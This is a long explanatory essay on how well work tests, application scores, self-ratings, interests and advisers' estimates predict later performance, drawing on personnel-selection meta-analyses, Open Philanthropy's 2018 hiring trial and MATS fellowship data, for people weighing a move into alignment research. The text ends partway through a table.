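Researchers more often test current employees than applicants, and compare the scores with the employees' current ratings. This is much quicker than waiting to see how applicants perform, but strictly speaking it doesn't show that the test predicts performance, because someone with five years in the job may have a high score and a high rating as a result of that experience. The shortcut can still work. Fine (2025) compared applicants with existing consumers at two large financial institutions and found that the same assessment did about equally well in both groups.

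Supervisors' ratings are also unreliable. When two supervisors rate the same worker, their ratings correlate at only about 0.5 to 0.6. Researchers want to know how well a test predicts a worker's performance, rather than one supervisor's opinion of it, so they divide the correlation between test scores and ratings by the square root of the ratings' reliability. If scores correlate at 0.26 with ratings that have a reliability of 0.60, the corrected correlation is 0.26 ÷ √0.60, or about 0.34.

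A single study often has only 40 to 70 employees. With 50 employees, a true correlation of 0.33 can easily come out as 0.1 or 0.5, so researchers average the results of many studies, which is called meta-analysis.

### From 0.54 to 0.33

Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, reviewed 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing staff. Work samples had the highest validity, at 0.54. Jonas Hallgren later cited this figure from 80,000 Hours in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, to support his proposal for courses in which people would spend several weeks trying out a field, with AI safety as the main example.

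Sackett, Zhang and colleagues re-examined the evidence in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) and found lower validity estimates for most selection methods.

| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions for everyone, scored answers) | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Life-history questionnaire, scored by which answers predicted performance before | 0.35 | 0.38 |
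| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of work experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The estimate for work samples fell the furthest because the two papers used different studies. The 0.54 comes from a review that predates modern meta-analysis. Sackett and colleagues replaced it with a 2005 meta-analysis of 54 studies and more than 10,000 people, in which the average correlation was 0.26. Correcting for unreliable measures of performance raised that to 0.33. All but one of the 54 studies tested current staff.

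The newer figure is better supported but still an average. Sackett and colleagues estimate that validity exceeds 0.21 for work samples and 0.18 for structured interviews in about nine out of ten settings. Structured interviews have the higher average but vary more, so a good work test can easily predict performance better than a mediocre structured interview.

### What the numbers mean for one person

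The formula for how often two judges agree also works for a test, if scores and performance both follow a bell curve. With a useless test, someone who scores above the median has a 50% chance of performing above the median. That chance rises to about 61% at a correlation of 0.33 and about 68% at 0.54.

Many people considering alignment research want to know whether they could be exceptional. Someone who scores in the top tenth on a work test has about a 23% chance of performing in the top tenth on the job if the correlation between test scores and job performance is 0.33, and about a 35% chance if it is 0.54. Both chances are more than double the 10% she had before taking the test, but she will still most likely perform below the top tenth.

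The same test can be very useful to an employer. Schmidt and Hunter report that output in managerial and professional jobs has a standard deviation of 48% of the average. An employer who hires the top-scoring tenth of a large pool can therefore expect about 28% more output per person than from hiring at random (0.33 × 1.75 × 48%, where 1.75 is the top tenth's average score in standard deviations above the mean). The employer's mistakes average out over many hires, which doesn't help a candidate deciding about a single career.

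Adding another kind of test helps a little. Schmidt and Hunter calculated that a work sample and a test of mental ability together would have a validity of 0.63. With the 2022 figures and the same overlap between the tests, the combined validity is only about 0.39. That raises the chance of above-median performance from 61% to 63%.

### Range restriction

Suppose eight people apply for a job and take a test. The table gives each person's score and how well they would perform if hired, from 1 (worst) to 8 (best).

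| Test score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 8 |

Across all eight applicants, the correlation between test score and job performance is 0.62. But if the employer hires only the four highest scorers, it never finds out how the others would have performed. Among those four, the correlation is only 0.23, a weakening called range restriction. The test was useful for choosing them, since their average performance is 6.25 and the others' is 2.75, yet it looks almost worthless in the data the employer can collect.

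Researchers can undo it if they know how much narrower the range of scores became. In a large pool, hiring the top half by test score shrinks the standard deviation to about 0.60 of what it was among all applicants. If *r* is the correlation among applicants and *s* is the remaining share of the standard deviation, the correlation among the people hired is:

*s* × *r* ÷ √(1 − *r*² × (1 − *s*²))

If *r* is 0.50 and *s* is 0.60, this gives 0.33. A researcher who observes 0.33 can recover the 0.50 only if she knows *s*.

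### The dispute over corrections

Most studies don't report how spread out the applicants' scores were. Meta-analysts used to measure how much selection had narrowed the spread in the few studies that did, then apply the same correction to every study. One review of mental ability tests in Europe raised its estimate from 0.40 to 0.62 this way, although 78% of its studies had tested current staff.

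Sackett and colleagues argue that this correction is far too large. Employers chose their current staff by some method other than the test, such as an interview. If interview ratings correlate at 0.5 with test scores, hiring the top half by interview leaves the standard deviation of test scores at 0.92 of its original value, so there is little to correct. Sackett and colleagues looked for pairs of selection methods with a correlation above 0.5 and found none. Where they had no trustworthy measure of how much hiring had narrowed the spread of scores, they made no correction.

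*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) challenged this reasoning. Defenders of the older figures point out that employers often re-examine a test they have already used for hiring, in which case current staff were hired partly on that test. Dismissals and promotions also remove people from both ends of the range. An estimate that researchers know to be too low is also still biased, even if it seems prudent.

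The defenders also cite evidence that mental ability tests correlate about equally well with performance among applicants and current staff, which suggests that the range of scores is about equally narrow in both groups. Sackett, Berry and colleagues, in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* (2023), answer that this comparison mixes two kinds of applicant study. In a 1984 review that separated them, the correlation was 0.34 among current staff, 0.30 among applicants whose scores the employer ignored, and 0.26 among applicants whose scores the employer used to hire. This pattern would be expected if range restriction matters mainly when employers use the test.

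The two sides also disagree about the old figure of 0.51 for mental ability. The observed correlation was 0.28. Correcting for unreliable ratings raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51. Hunter had no data on applicants, so he pooled employees from many jobs and treated them as the applicants. Their scores were about 50% more spread out than those of employees in a single job. When Sackett and colleagues applied nearly the same method to a newer set of studies covering about 38,000 people, the pooled scores were only 6% more spread out.

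*Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, a reply to Oh and colleagues, stresses that a correction is preferable whenever researchers have the information to make one. The remaining disagreement is about what to do when that information is missing. In that case, leaving out the correction seems better for studies of current staff, unless there is reason to think that the employer hired them with a very similar test.

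Later work has not ended the argument. Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2024), in *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, pooled 153 samples from this century and estimated the validity of mental ability tests at only 0.22. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "considered estimation" versus "conservative estimation"*, discussed how cautious such estimates should be. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, still defend the use of these tests in hiring and admissions.

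The outcome matters much less for work samples, because neither the 0.54 nor the 0.33 includes a correction for range restriction. The largest correction that Sackett and colleagues consider plausible would raise 0.33 to 0.36. Even a correction as large as Hunter's would raise it only to about 0.46, which would increase the chance of above-median performance from 61% to 65%.

### From ordinary jobs to research

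Schmidt and Hunter say their conclusions apply mainly to jobs of medium complexity, such as skilled manual work and mid-level office work. Their closest evidence on research comes from tests of mental ability, whose validity rose from 0.23 in unskilled jobs to 0.58 in professional and managerial ones. If work tests follow the same pattern, their validity for research jobs should be higher than their average of 0.33. But those figures include Hunter's disputed correction, and work tests may not follow the same pattern as tests of mental ability.

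Other evidence points to a lower figure. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability Validity Coefficients*, found that mental ability tests now predict performance much less well than they used to. They think this is because employers increasingly require degrees, so applicants for a given job are already similar. Applicants for alignment research have often come through selective universities and technical jobs, so a test may have trouble telling them apart too.

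Complex work is also harder to rate. Supervisors' ratings have a reliability of about 0.60 in simple jobs and 0.48 in complex ones, and research mentors may agree with each other even less, since it can take years to learn whether an idea was good. If a fellowship's coding test barely correlates with mentors' ratings, that may be because the ratings are unreliable.

An even bigger difference for a newcomer is that employers can use work samples only with people who already know the job. The studies compared trained workers with one another, so someone who takes a coding test after a month of Python can infer little from the 0.33 about how good she could become in three years.

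The studies also measured overall performance in jobs where someone else had usually decided what needed doing. A work test, like a short project, is therefore better evidence that someone would be a good research contributor than that she would be a good lead.

The methods at the top of the 2022 list all use questions about the job or tasks that imitate it, and Sackett and colleagues suggest that this close match helps explain their success. This finding probably does carry over to choosing a research direction, so a small piece of real research should be a better test than a general puzzle test.

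There is little evidence on how well longer trials predict job performance, though they should show more than a work test. Schmidt and Hunter give a validity of 0.44 for job tryouts, in which an employer hires people after minimal screening and judges them over six to eight months. The figure comes from a 1972 technical report on the petroleum industry, and Sackett and colleagues did not use it because they could find almost no detail about how it was derived. Schmidt and Hunter also warn that supervisors dislike dismissing people, so many gradually lower their standards until nearly everyone passes, and mentors may be tempted to do the same.

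### Open Philanthropy's 2018 hiring round

Luke Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (2019) describes how Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, used both work tests and a long trial to hire research analysts. These analysts investigate questions such as how much good a set of past grants has done. Like conceptual research, this work often has no established method and no known answers to check results against.

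Applicants to Open Philanthropy went through a résumé screen, three paid remote work tests, and an interview. More than a hundred had very strong résumés and seemed to share the organisation's aims. Muehlhauser counts 58 people as the best performers on the work tests. Open Philanthropy invited 17 applicants to a three-month paid trial in person, and 12 took part. It hired four of them, and hired one other applicant without a trial because they had done so well on the work tests.

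The organisation had trouble designing good tests. It adapted some from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had refined them over several years. These seemed fairer and more reliable, but were less relevant to the job. A new test that imitated evaluating a possible grant was closer to the job, but may have favoured people who already knew certain ideas. Someone setting herself a test faces the same trade-off, because exercises with known solutions are easier to grade but less like research than new problems are.

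Even with the trial, in most cases the hiring team didn't feel it could tell who would fit until about two months in. Muehlhauser doubted that a better process could get this much below four to six weeks. He blamed the work itself as well as the tests. Much of the work was new to the organisation, so it had no finished examples to show the trialists, and they weren't sure how it would judge them. They also found the trial more stressful than the organisers had expected.

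The account doesn't show that the work tests failed. The trialists had already passed a résumé screen, the tests and usually an interview, so they were probably much more alike than the original applicants, which is range restriction again. The tests may have been good at removing people who would have struggled, yet of little use for choosing among the 12 who were left. Open Philanthropy would have had to hire some people with low scores to find out whether the tests had removed the right people.

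The trial took 36 months of people's working time and produced four hires, or nine months per hire. Muehlhauser expected to run smaller trials in future and to tailor more of the work to each person.

Eight of the 12 did not get a job, but they had little reason to think they were unsuited to this kind of research. The organisation wanted people who could contribute almost immediately, because it lacked the materials to train others. Muehlhauser suspected that several of the candidates it turned down could excel there later.

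## What a fellowship's records show about early signals in alignment research

Open Philanthropy's trial involved 12 people doing general research. MATS takes more than a hundred fellows at a time, and its records link each fellow's application to later mentor ratings. Most of the figures below come from MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of the fellowship's selection data published online in May 2026. It covers five cohorts, though mentors had not yet rated the latest, from summer 2026.

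The analysis is unsigned, so it may not be an official account. Its summaries sometimes contradict its tables, and the tables are the better guide. They fit the selection rate of about 4–7% that MATS gives applicants on its website.

### Who got through in summer 2026

Applicants first described their background and motivation, and a language model removed those who clearly fell short. Language models then graded the remaining applications. For empirical research, MATS combined the grades into a central score:

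central score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

The highest scorers went on to the mentors, who work in groups called streams. Each stream reviewed its own applicants, often with an interview or a work test, and ranked the ones it wanted. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
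| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentors' review | 804 | 36% |
| Drew a stream's interest, such as an interview | 519 | 24% |
| Got a place on at least one stream's ranking | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

The 63 people who got a ranking but no offer went on a waiting list. About two-thirds of the applicants without an offer had dropped out before the mentors' review. Some of them may have been good researchers in the wrong field. MATS multiplied an applicant's research grade by 0.6 if their experience was far from the work of the streams they applied to, and this could happen even to an excellent physicist.

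About 6.4% of the people who chose the empirical track got an offer, compared with 5.2% of those who chose theory. This doesn't show that theory is harder to get into, because people could choose several tracks, and some who chose theory may have got an offer from an empirical stream.

MATS has become much more selective since it first took open applications. By its own count, it accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, 15% in winter 2023–24 and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% in summer 2025 if people who didn't finish every stage are excluded. Completed applications grew from 1,184 in summer 2024 to 2,210 in summer 2026, according to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*.

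### Predicting who gets in

MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that among the 791 empirical research applicants whose applications reached mentors, the central score predicted which ones mentors would rank with an AUC of 0.68. The AUC was 0.82 among all 1,683 people who applied for empirical research, but MATS also used the score to decide whose applications mentors would see, so most low scorers had no chance of a ranking.

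Even the 0.68 figure only measures how well the score predicts mentors' choices, which are themselves predictions about applicants. If mentors and the central score both favour people with published papers, they will agree even if papers have nothing to do with how well someone works. To find out whether a signal predicts performance, MATS has to compare it with what fellows did after they arrived.

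### The coding test

MATS can make that comparison for a general programming test run by the company CodeSignal. Fellows in the seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts, the three before summer 2026, all took the same version. Mentors rated fellows on skill in their field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the test scores with the average of these four ratings.

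| Cohort | AUC for admission | Fellows with a score and a rating | Correlation with mentors' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| Eighth | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| Ninth | 0.78 | 71 | 0.02 |

The test predicted admission to MATS fairly well but did not predict later ratings. The three correlations average about −0.09, and the true figure for admitted fellows probably lies between −0.23 and 0.06, which rules out a strong positive relationship in that group.

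It doesn't follow that coding skill is irrelevant, because mentors never rated the people MATS turned away. Range restriction is part of the problem. Another part is that someone with a poor coding score usually needs a compensating strength to get in. In an invented example, 16 people apply, one with each combination of a coding score from 1 to 4 and a research score from 1 to 4. Their performance would be:

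performance = coding score + 2 × research score

Coding matters here by construction, and across all 16 people its correlation with performance is 0.45. The programme admits the six whose two scores add up to at least 6:

| Coding score | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research score | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Performance | 10 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

Among these six, average performance is 10 at every coding score, so the correlation is zero. The weakest coder got in only because she had the top research score.

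Hints of this trade-off appear in the real data. In all three cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores got lower ratings for commitment to the mission, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. We would expect this if MATS had accepted some strong programmers despite a weaker interest in AI safety. Many fellows may also have been too good for the test to tell apart. In winter 2023–24, 40% of those accepted had the maximum score, compared with 15% of applicants.

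In summer 2026, MATS also let 14 people through to the mentors because their coding scores were in the top tenth, although their central scores were too low. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 people with the lowest central scores among those who got through in the usual way (MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*). This is weak evidence that the people let through for their coding scores would have done well as fellows, because those scores may have influenced the mentors' rankings.

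The unsigned analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. This is reasonable if MATS mainly wants to choose among strong applicants, but if it stopped screening for coding altogether, fellows' skills would vary more and the missing correlation might appear. For winter 2027, MATS still gave some empirical applicants a three-to-five-hour coding assessment. A newcomer with a low score shouldn't conclude that programming doesn't matter. If she is already in a fellowship, though, her score barely predicts how she will rank among the other fellows.

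### Predicting ratings from the whole application

MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines applicants' coding scores with their education, counts of relevant experience and, for the eighth and ninth cohorts, reviewers' grades for research independence, publications, technical work and motivation. The best-fitting combination accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings (R²) in the three cohorts, respectively.

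The site's summary puts the share at 25% at most, but two of its own three figures are higher. They are also likely to be too optimistic, because a formula with many features will fit some of the luck in a small sample. Nine useless features would be expected to produce an R² of about 0.17 among 55 fellows. With *n* fellows and *k* features, the usual adjustment is:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (*n* − 1) ÷ (*n* − *k* − 1)

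The features appear to number five in the seventh cohort and nine in the other two, which gives:

| Cohort | Fellows | R² | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 57 | 0.08 | About 0 |
| Eighth | 67 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Ninth | 55 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

Human judgement seems to have supplied much of the useful information. In MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, the reviewers' four grades alone had an R² of 0.16 in the eighth cohort and 0.18 in the ninth, compared with 0.05 and 0.06 for a language model's counts of relevant experience. After adjustment, the grades account for about 12% of the variation in both cohorts, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.35, which is close to the 0.33 that Sackett and colleagues found for work samples in ordinary jobs. The comparison with the language model isn't quite fair, because MATS's full automated grading in 2026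 used much more than these counts.

References from AI safety organisations resemble the coding test. Of all reference types, they best predicted whether mentors would rank an applicant. Fellows who had one also got slightly higher ratings, averaging 7.65 out of 10 compared with 7.31, but adding whether a fellow had one to the reviewers' grades did not improve predictions of those ratings (MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*). An applicant without such a reference has a harder time getting in, but has little reason to expect to do worse during the fellowship.

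### Tests of research taste and engineering

In summer 2026, some streams used a test of research taste. This is especially interesting because taste is what short projects mostly fail to test. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 people who took it:

| Result | People | Share whom mentors ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
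| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |
| Flagged for cheating with AI | 24 | 12% |

Mentors were about four times as likely to rank someone in the top-scoring group as someone in the lowest, but the AUC was only 0.63. They ranked fewer than half of the top group, and about a quarter of those they ranked had scored in one of the two groups below "meets expectations".

The test seems fairly consistent. MATS's *Part D — Convergent & exploratory analyses* reports a correlation of 0.64 between the test's two halves, which implies a reliability of about 0.78 for the whole test by the Spearman-Brown formula. The test also barely correlates with the central score (0.03), so it adds information that the application lacked. It is still unclear whether that information is about research taste. The people flagged for cheating scored about the same on average as the top group,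 so someone could score well by using an AI system.

Mentors may have consulted the scores when making their rankings, so the scores may have predicted the rankings partly by influencing them. The analysis came too early to compare the scores with fellows' performance. Until MATS makes that comparison, a low score is a poor reason to give up on becoming a research lead.

A five-hour engineering task offered a more independent check, because its designers hadn't used MATS's grading criteria. Anthropic and OpenAI set the task for applicants to a stream they run together, and 87 people completed it. Their results correlated at 0.05 with MATS's central score and 0.15 with the coding test (MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*).

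This null result is weak evidence that there is no correlation with the coding test, because the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.08 to 0.36. Range restriction applies here too, since these 87 people had already passed several rounds of selection. Even so, a strong applicant who does badly on one programming test may still do well on another.

### How good a yardstick mentors' ratings are

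MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that a single factor accounted for 60–69% of the variation in mentors' four ratings in each of four cohorts. The analysis attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor who is pleased with a fellow rates everything highly. That is plausible, but good researchers may also be better at several things. To distinguish between the two explanations, MATS would need several mentors to rate the same fellow independently.

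Other measures of success are only weakly related to the ratings. Reviewers' grades for fellows' research plans correlated with mentors' ratings at 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in the three cohorts, and had almost no relationship with whether the fellow later published anything (MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*). Publications are also a slow measure, since only 12 of the 87 fellows from the ninth cohort had one when the analysis appeared. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* says a fellow's impact can't be judged until 3 to 12 months after the programme.

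The average rating also stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the sixth cohort to the ninth. Changes in selection may have made no difference to quality, or mentors may expect more as fellows improve, which would keep the average flat.

The reliability of MATS mentors' ratings is unknown. If it is 0.5, about the same as for supervisors' ratings in complex jobs, half of the variation in the ratings is noise that no application could predict. The 12% that reviewers' grades account for would be about a quarter of the rest.

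Even if mentors agreed more, it would still be unclear which qualities they should reward. MATS staff have said that more and more mentors care mainly about research execution rather than knowledge of AI safety strategy. A high rating from such a mentor is weak evidence that someone would make a good research lead.

### A student programme that stopped being selective

A group at Yale had the same difficulty with a discussion programme on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its organisers interviewed applicants and admitted about 15 each term. After some people who had barely got in became very involved, the organisers compared interview scores with later involvement in the group. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports correlations of −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07 over four rounds.

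One commenter attributed the result to range restriction. The organisers replied that they had admitted most interviewees in some rounds, which makes this explanation less convincing. The rounds were small, and the true correlation for autumn 2019 could have been anywhere from −0.37 to 0.69. If each of the four rounds had about 15 people, the average correlation is −0.05, with a plausible range of about −0.35 to 0.25.

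Involvement in a student group is also very different from success in research, so these results are weak evidence of who would make a good alignment researcher. More usefully, the organisers admitted everyone they interviewed in the next round, so they could see how the low scorers turned out. MATS could learn something similar by admitting a few people at random from just below its cut-off.

### What a rejection tells

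Suppose that 15% of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, or 330 people, would do well in alignment research, and that half of the 126 offers went to them. The 15% and the half are assumptions, since nobody knows how the applicants without offers would have done. Then 63 of the 330 got offers and 267 didn't, which is about 13% of the 2,077 people without an offer. A rejection would therefore lower a typical applicant's estimated chance of doing well only from 15% to 13%, while an offer would raise it to 50%.

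Better selection wouldn't make much difference. If all 126 offers had gone to people who would do well, another 204 such people would still have been rejected, and a rejected applicant's chance of doing well would be about 10%. A rejection is stronger evidence if few applicants are suitable. If only 6% of applicants would do well and half of the offers went to them, a rejection would lower the chance from 6% to about 3%.

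The stage at which someone drops out matters more than the rejection itself. Keep the original assumptions and add a third, that 25% of the 804 people who reached the mentors would do well:

| Outcome | People | Would do well | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out before the mentors' review | 1,399 | 129 | 9% |
| Reached the mentors, no offer | 678 | 138 | 20% |
| Offer | 126 | 63 | 50% |

An applicant who is rejected at the mentor stage should be more hopeful than before she applied, because she passed the first two stages. The 63 people on the waiting list have even more reason for hope, since at least one stream wanted to work with them.

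Mentors also disagree about the same person. The correlation between the central score and a stream's ranking was typically about 0.20, and in some streams it was negative. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes interviews with 12 mentors in 2024, five of whom made offers. Had the applicant applied only to the other seven, they would have received no offers. The whole application took 31 hours, though the applicant thought most people spent less.

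Applying more widely seems sensible. At the part-time programme SPAR, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects in autumn 2025 got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Keener or better-prepared people may apply to more projects, so the number of applications probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Reapplying may also help. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 15.2% of people who had applied to MATS before and 6.2% of first-time applicants. Among the empirical applicants who reached the mentors, the figures were 25.9% and 14.6% (MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*). MATS plays down this second gap, but it is still large. It may be partly because people who came close, or have improved since, are more likely to reapply. MATS tells applicants that an earlier attempt doesn't count against them and that it routinely accepts people who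 have applied many times. Programmes have an interest in encouraging more applications, but the figures are consistent with this advice.

Repeated rejections do add up, but slowly. Under the original assumptions, five rejections from equally selective programmes would lower an applicant's chance from 15% to about 7% if each programme judged her independently. Programmes rarely do, because they read much the same application and may all dislike the same gap in it, so the true fall is probably smaller. If she keeps being rejected at the first stage, she should find out what her application lacks before drawing conclusions about her research ability.

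## Self-ratings, enjoyment, advice and early track record

Most newcomers must decide whether to continue before any employer or fellowship has assessed them. They go by how good they think they are, how much they like the work, what other people tell them and how their first attempts turned out. Researchers have measured how informative each of these signals is in students, employees and established scientists, rather than in people trying alignment research.

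### How well people judge their own ability

*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses that compared people's ratings of their own ability with their test scores, grades or supervisors' ratings. The average correlation was 0.29. If self-ratings and performance both follow a bell curve, someone whose self-rating is above the median self-rating has about a 59% chance of performing above the median.

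People judged their command of a language best, at 0.63, probably because they constantly find out whether they got it right. They were worst at judging nonverbal skills, such as telling from a face whether someone is lying, at 0.09. Hardly anyone learns how often they guess wrong about that. Several other conditions also seemed to matter:

| Condition | Correlation | Opposite condition | Correlation |
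|---|---|---|---|
| Rating a specific skill | 0.28 | Rating a general ability | 0.18 |
| Objective scoring | 0.30 | Scoring by another person's judgement | 0.22 |
| Familiar task | 0.32 | Unfamiliar task | 0.26 |
| Simple task | 0.32 | Complex task | 0.20 |
| Rating after the task | 0.29 | Rating before the task | 0.27 |

A beginner who asks herself whether she would make a good alignment researcher is rating her general ability at complex, unfamiliar work that other people will judge. Her answer is probably less accurate than the average self-rating. If self-ratings and performance have a correlation of 0.2, someone who rates herself above the median has a 56% chance of being above it. But the differences in the table are mostly small, Zell and Krizan didn't test whether chance could explain them, and the figures for familiarity and complexity come from only two meta-analyses each.

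She can get a better answer by asking a narrower question. In *Self-perceptions of creativity do not always reflect actual creative performance* (2014), people's ratings of their creativity on particular tasks were related to their performance on those tasks, but their general confidence in their creativity was not. "Can I find the bug in this script within three hours?" is a better question than "Am I good at research?", and she can check her answer the same day.

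Surprisingly, people's self-ratings were hardly more accurate after a task than before it. Zell and Krizan point to evidence that people with a low opinion of themselves find a task harder than confident people do, even when both do equally well. If someone found a project a struggle, that may partly reflect how confident she was at the start, so she should compare her result with a published solution or another beginner's attempt.

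These correlations don't show whether people overrate or underrate themselves. If everyone overrated themselves by exactly 20 points, the correlation would still be 1. The synthesis therefore gives a beginner no reason to adjust her self-rating up or down. She can measure her own bias by predicting how long each of ten exercises will take and then timing herself. If the exercises take, on average, twice as long as she predicted, she can double her next estimate.

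### What interest predicts

Career questionnaires often sort interests into six types, following the psychologist John Holland. Investigative interests, for example, include studying complex problems, and Conventional interests include handling data in an orderly way. A person and a job each get a score for each type, and the closer the two sets of scores, the better the match.

Nye, Su and colleagues (2012), in *Vocational interests and performance*, combined 60 studies of how interests relate to performance and persistence. *Interest congruence and performance* (2017) combined 92 studies, looking only at performance. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2011), in *Are you interested?*, combined 74 studies, and their main figures are for a person's score on a single interest. Hoff, Song and colleagues (2020) combined 105 studies of nearly 40,000 people to look at satisfaction. The table takes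 the 2012 and 2020 results from Ertl, Hartmann and Wunderlich (2022), *Impact of Interest Congruence on Study Outcomes*.

| Outcome | Correlation with the match between interests and job | Correlation with a single interest score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance in the job | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.14 and 0.16 |
| Performance in training | – | 0.26 |
| Staying in the job | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Satisfaction with the job | 0.19 | – |

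The match between a person's interests and their work appears to predict performance about twice as well as interest alone, and about as well as a work test. However, reviews from 2011 and 2012 reached different estimates for the match. 80,000 Hours' list of selection methods, taken from Sackett and colleagues, gives interests a validity of only 0.24. The figure for training suggests that interest may matter more while people are still learning, which is encouraging for newcomers.

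The low correlation with satisfaction is harder to reconcile with the common advice to follow your interests. Hoff says in Fickman's *Job Interest Not a Big Predictor of Job Satisfaction* that supervisors, colleagues and pay matter too, so people can be very satisfied with work they merely don't hate. But 80,000 Hours thinks the biggest predictor of satisfaction is how engaging the work is from hour to hour. Both could be right, because someone can like investigating things in general and still find a particular research job dull.

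A broader measure of fit gives a very different pattern. *Expected Utility of Interest Inventories in Employee Selection* (Mandelke, Shoenfelt and Brown) cites a 2005 meta-analysis in which fit between person and job correlated at 0.56 with satisfaction, −0.46 with intending to quit and only 0.20 with performance. The 0.56 is probably too high, because such studies often ask employees to rate their own fit as well as their satisfaction, and someone who is happy because of a kind boss may rate both highly. Still, feeling suited to a kind of work seems to be better evidence that a person will want to stay in it than that she will be good at it.

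A more basic weakness is that the three kinds of alignment research (running experiments, proving theorems and arguing about threat models) would probably all count as Investigative. The questionnaires' predictive value can also differ between closely related fields. Ertl and colleagues describe a study in which matching interests predicted which students would stay in chemistry but not which would stay in biology. A newcomer has to try both experiments and proofs to find out which she prefers.

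### Boredom in a first project

One anecdote suggests how easily people can misread their own reactions. The career changer who wrote *Python & Fellowship Tests* gave up on pure research after disliking all but one of the fellowship essays. The exception was about a paper on how well language models can code, which the writer found really interesting, so the trouble may have been the other topics rather than research itself.

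A programmer who hesitated to apply for alignment jobs said they enjoyed thinking about alignment, but were tired after a day's paid work and found it hard to write anything clear enough to show a funder. They also believed that nobody measured their best abilities, such as learning fast and having ideas. That may be true, but general self-ratings like this predict performance poorly. Their tiredness in the evenings was also weak evidence of how they would feel doing research in the morning. They were about to start the online part of a MATS stream, which would be a fairer test.

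The first hours of a project are often unlike the later ones, so a beginner should record which hours bored her. Suppose she spends 20 hours on a first experiment and notes after each hour whether she would gladly do another hour of the same thing. She is bored for the nine hours she spends installing software and fixing error messages, absorbed for the six she spends reading the model's outputs, and indifferent for the five she spends writing up. The experiment was dull on average, but installation will take far less time in her next project, and she liked reading outputs, which researchers keep doing for years. If she had enjoyed only the novelty of learning new tools, that enjoyment would have been a misleading sign of how much she would like later work.

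*Misfit matters* distinguishes a job that offers too little of something from one that offers too much. A person who loves programming might be bored because an AI agent wrote all the code, and she could choose a project that leaves more of the coding to her. Another person might not mind reading papers but find that they fill her whole week. She might do better in a team that divides the work differently.

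If reading outputs bores her in three projects on different topics, even when she is rested and no longer struggling with the software, she should take that seriously. 80,000 Hours' *Advanced series* advises people to be wary of work that doesn't excite them, because they will find it hard to put in the effort needed to perform well, though it doesn't consider excitement a reliable predictor of success. Boredom is weaker evidence about her ability. If interest match and job performance correlate at 0.3, about 40% of people with a below-median match still perform above the median.

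### Why several advisers are better than one

80,000 Hours suggests asking experts in a field to assess your chances and averaging five or more predictions. It cites no study for the number five, but arithmetic partly supports averaging.

Suppose five researchers estimate a newcomer's chance of getting a research job within two years at 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 70%, and the right figure is 40%. Their estimates are off by 16 percentage points on average. The average of their estimates is 44%, which is off by only 4 points because the high and low errors partly cancel. If all five estimates had been too high, their average would have been off by as much as the typical estimate.

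Advisers who know each other tend to be wrong in the same direction. If each adviser's typical error is *s*, and the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of *ρ*, the typical error of the average of *n* advisers is:

*s* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) ÷ *n*)

With a typical error of 20 percentage points for one adviser, this gives:

| Advisers | Error if their mistakes are unrelated | Error if their mistakes correlate at 0.5 |
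|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
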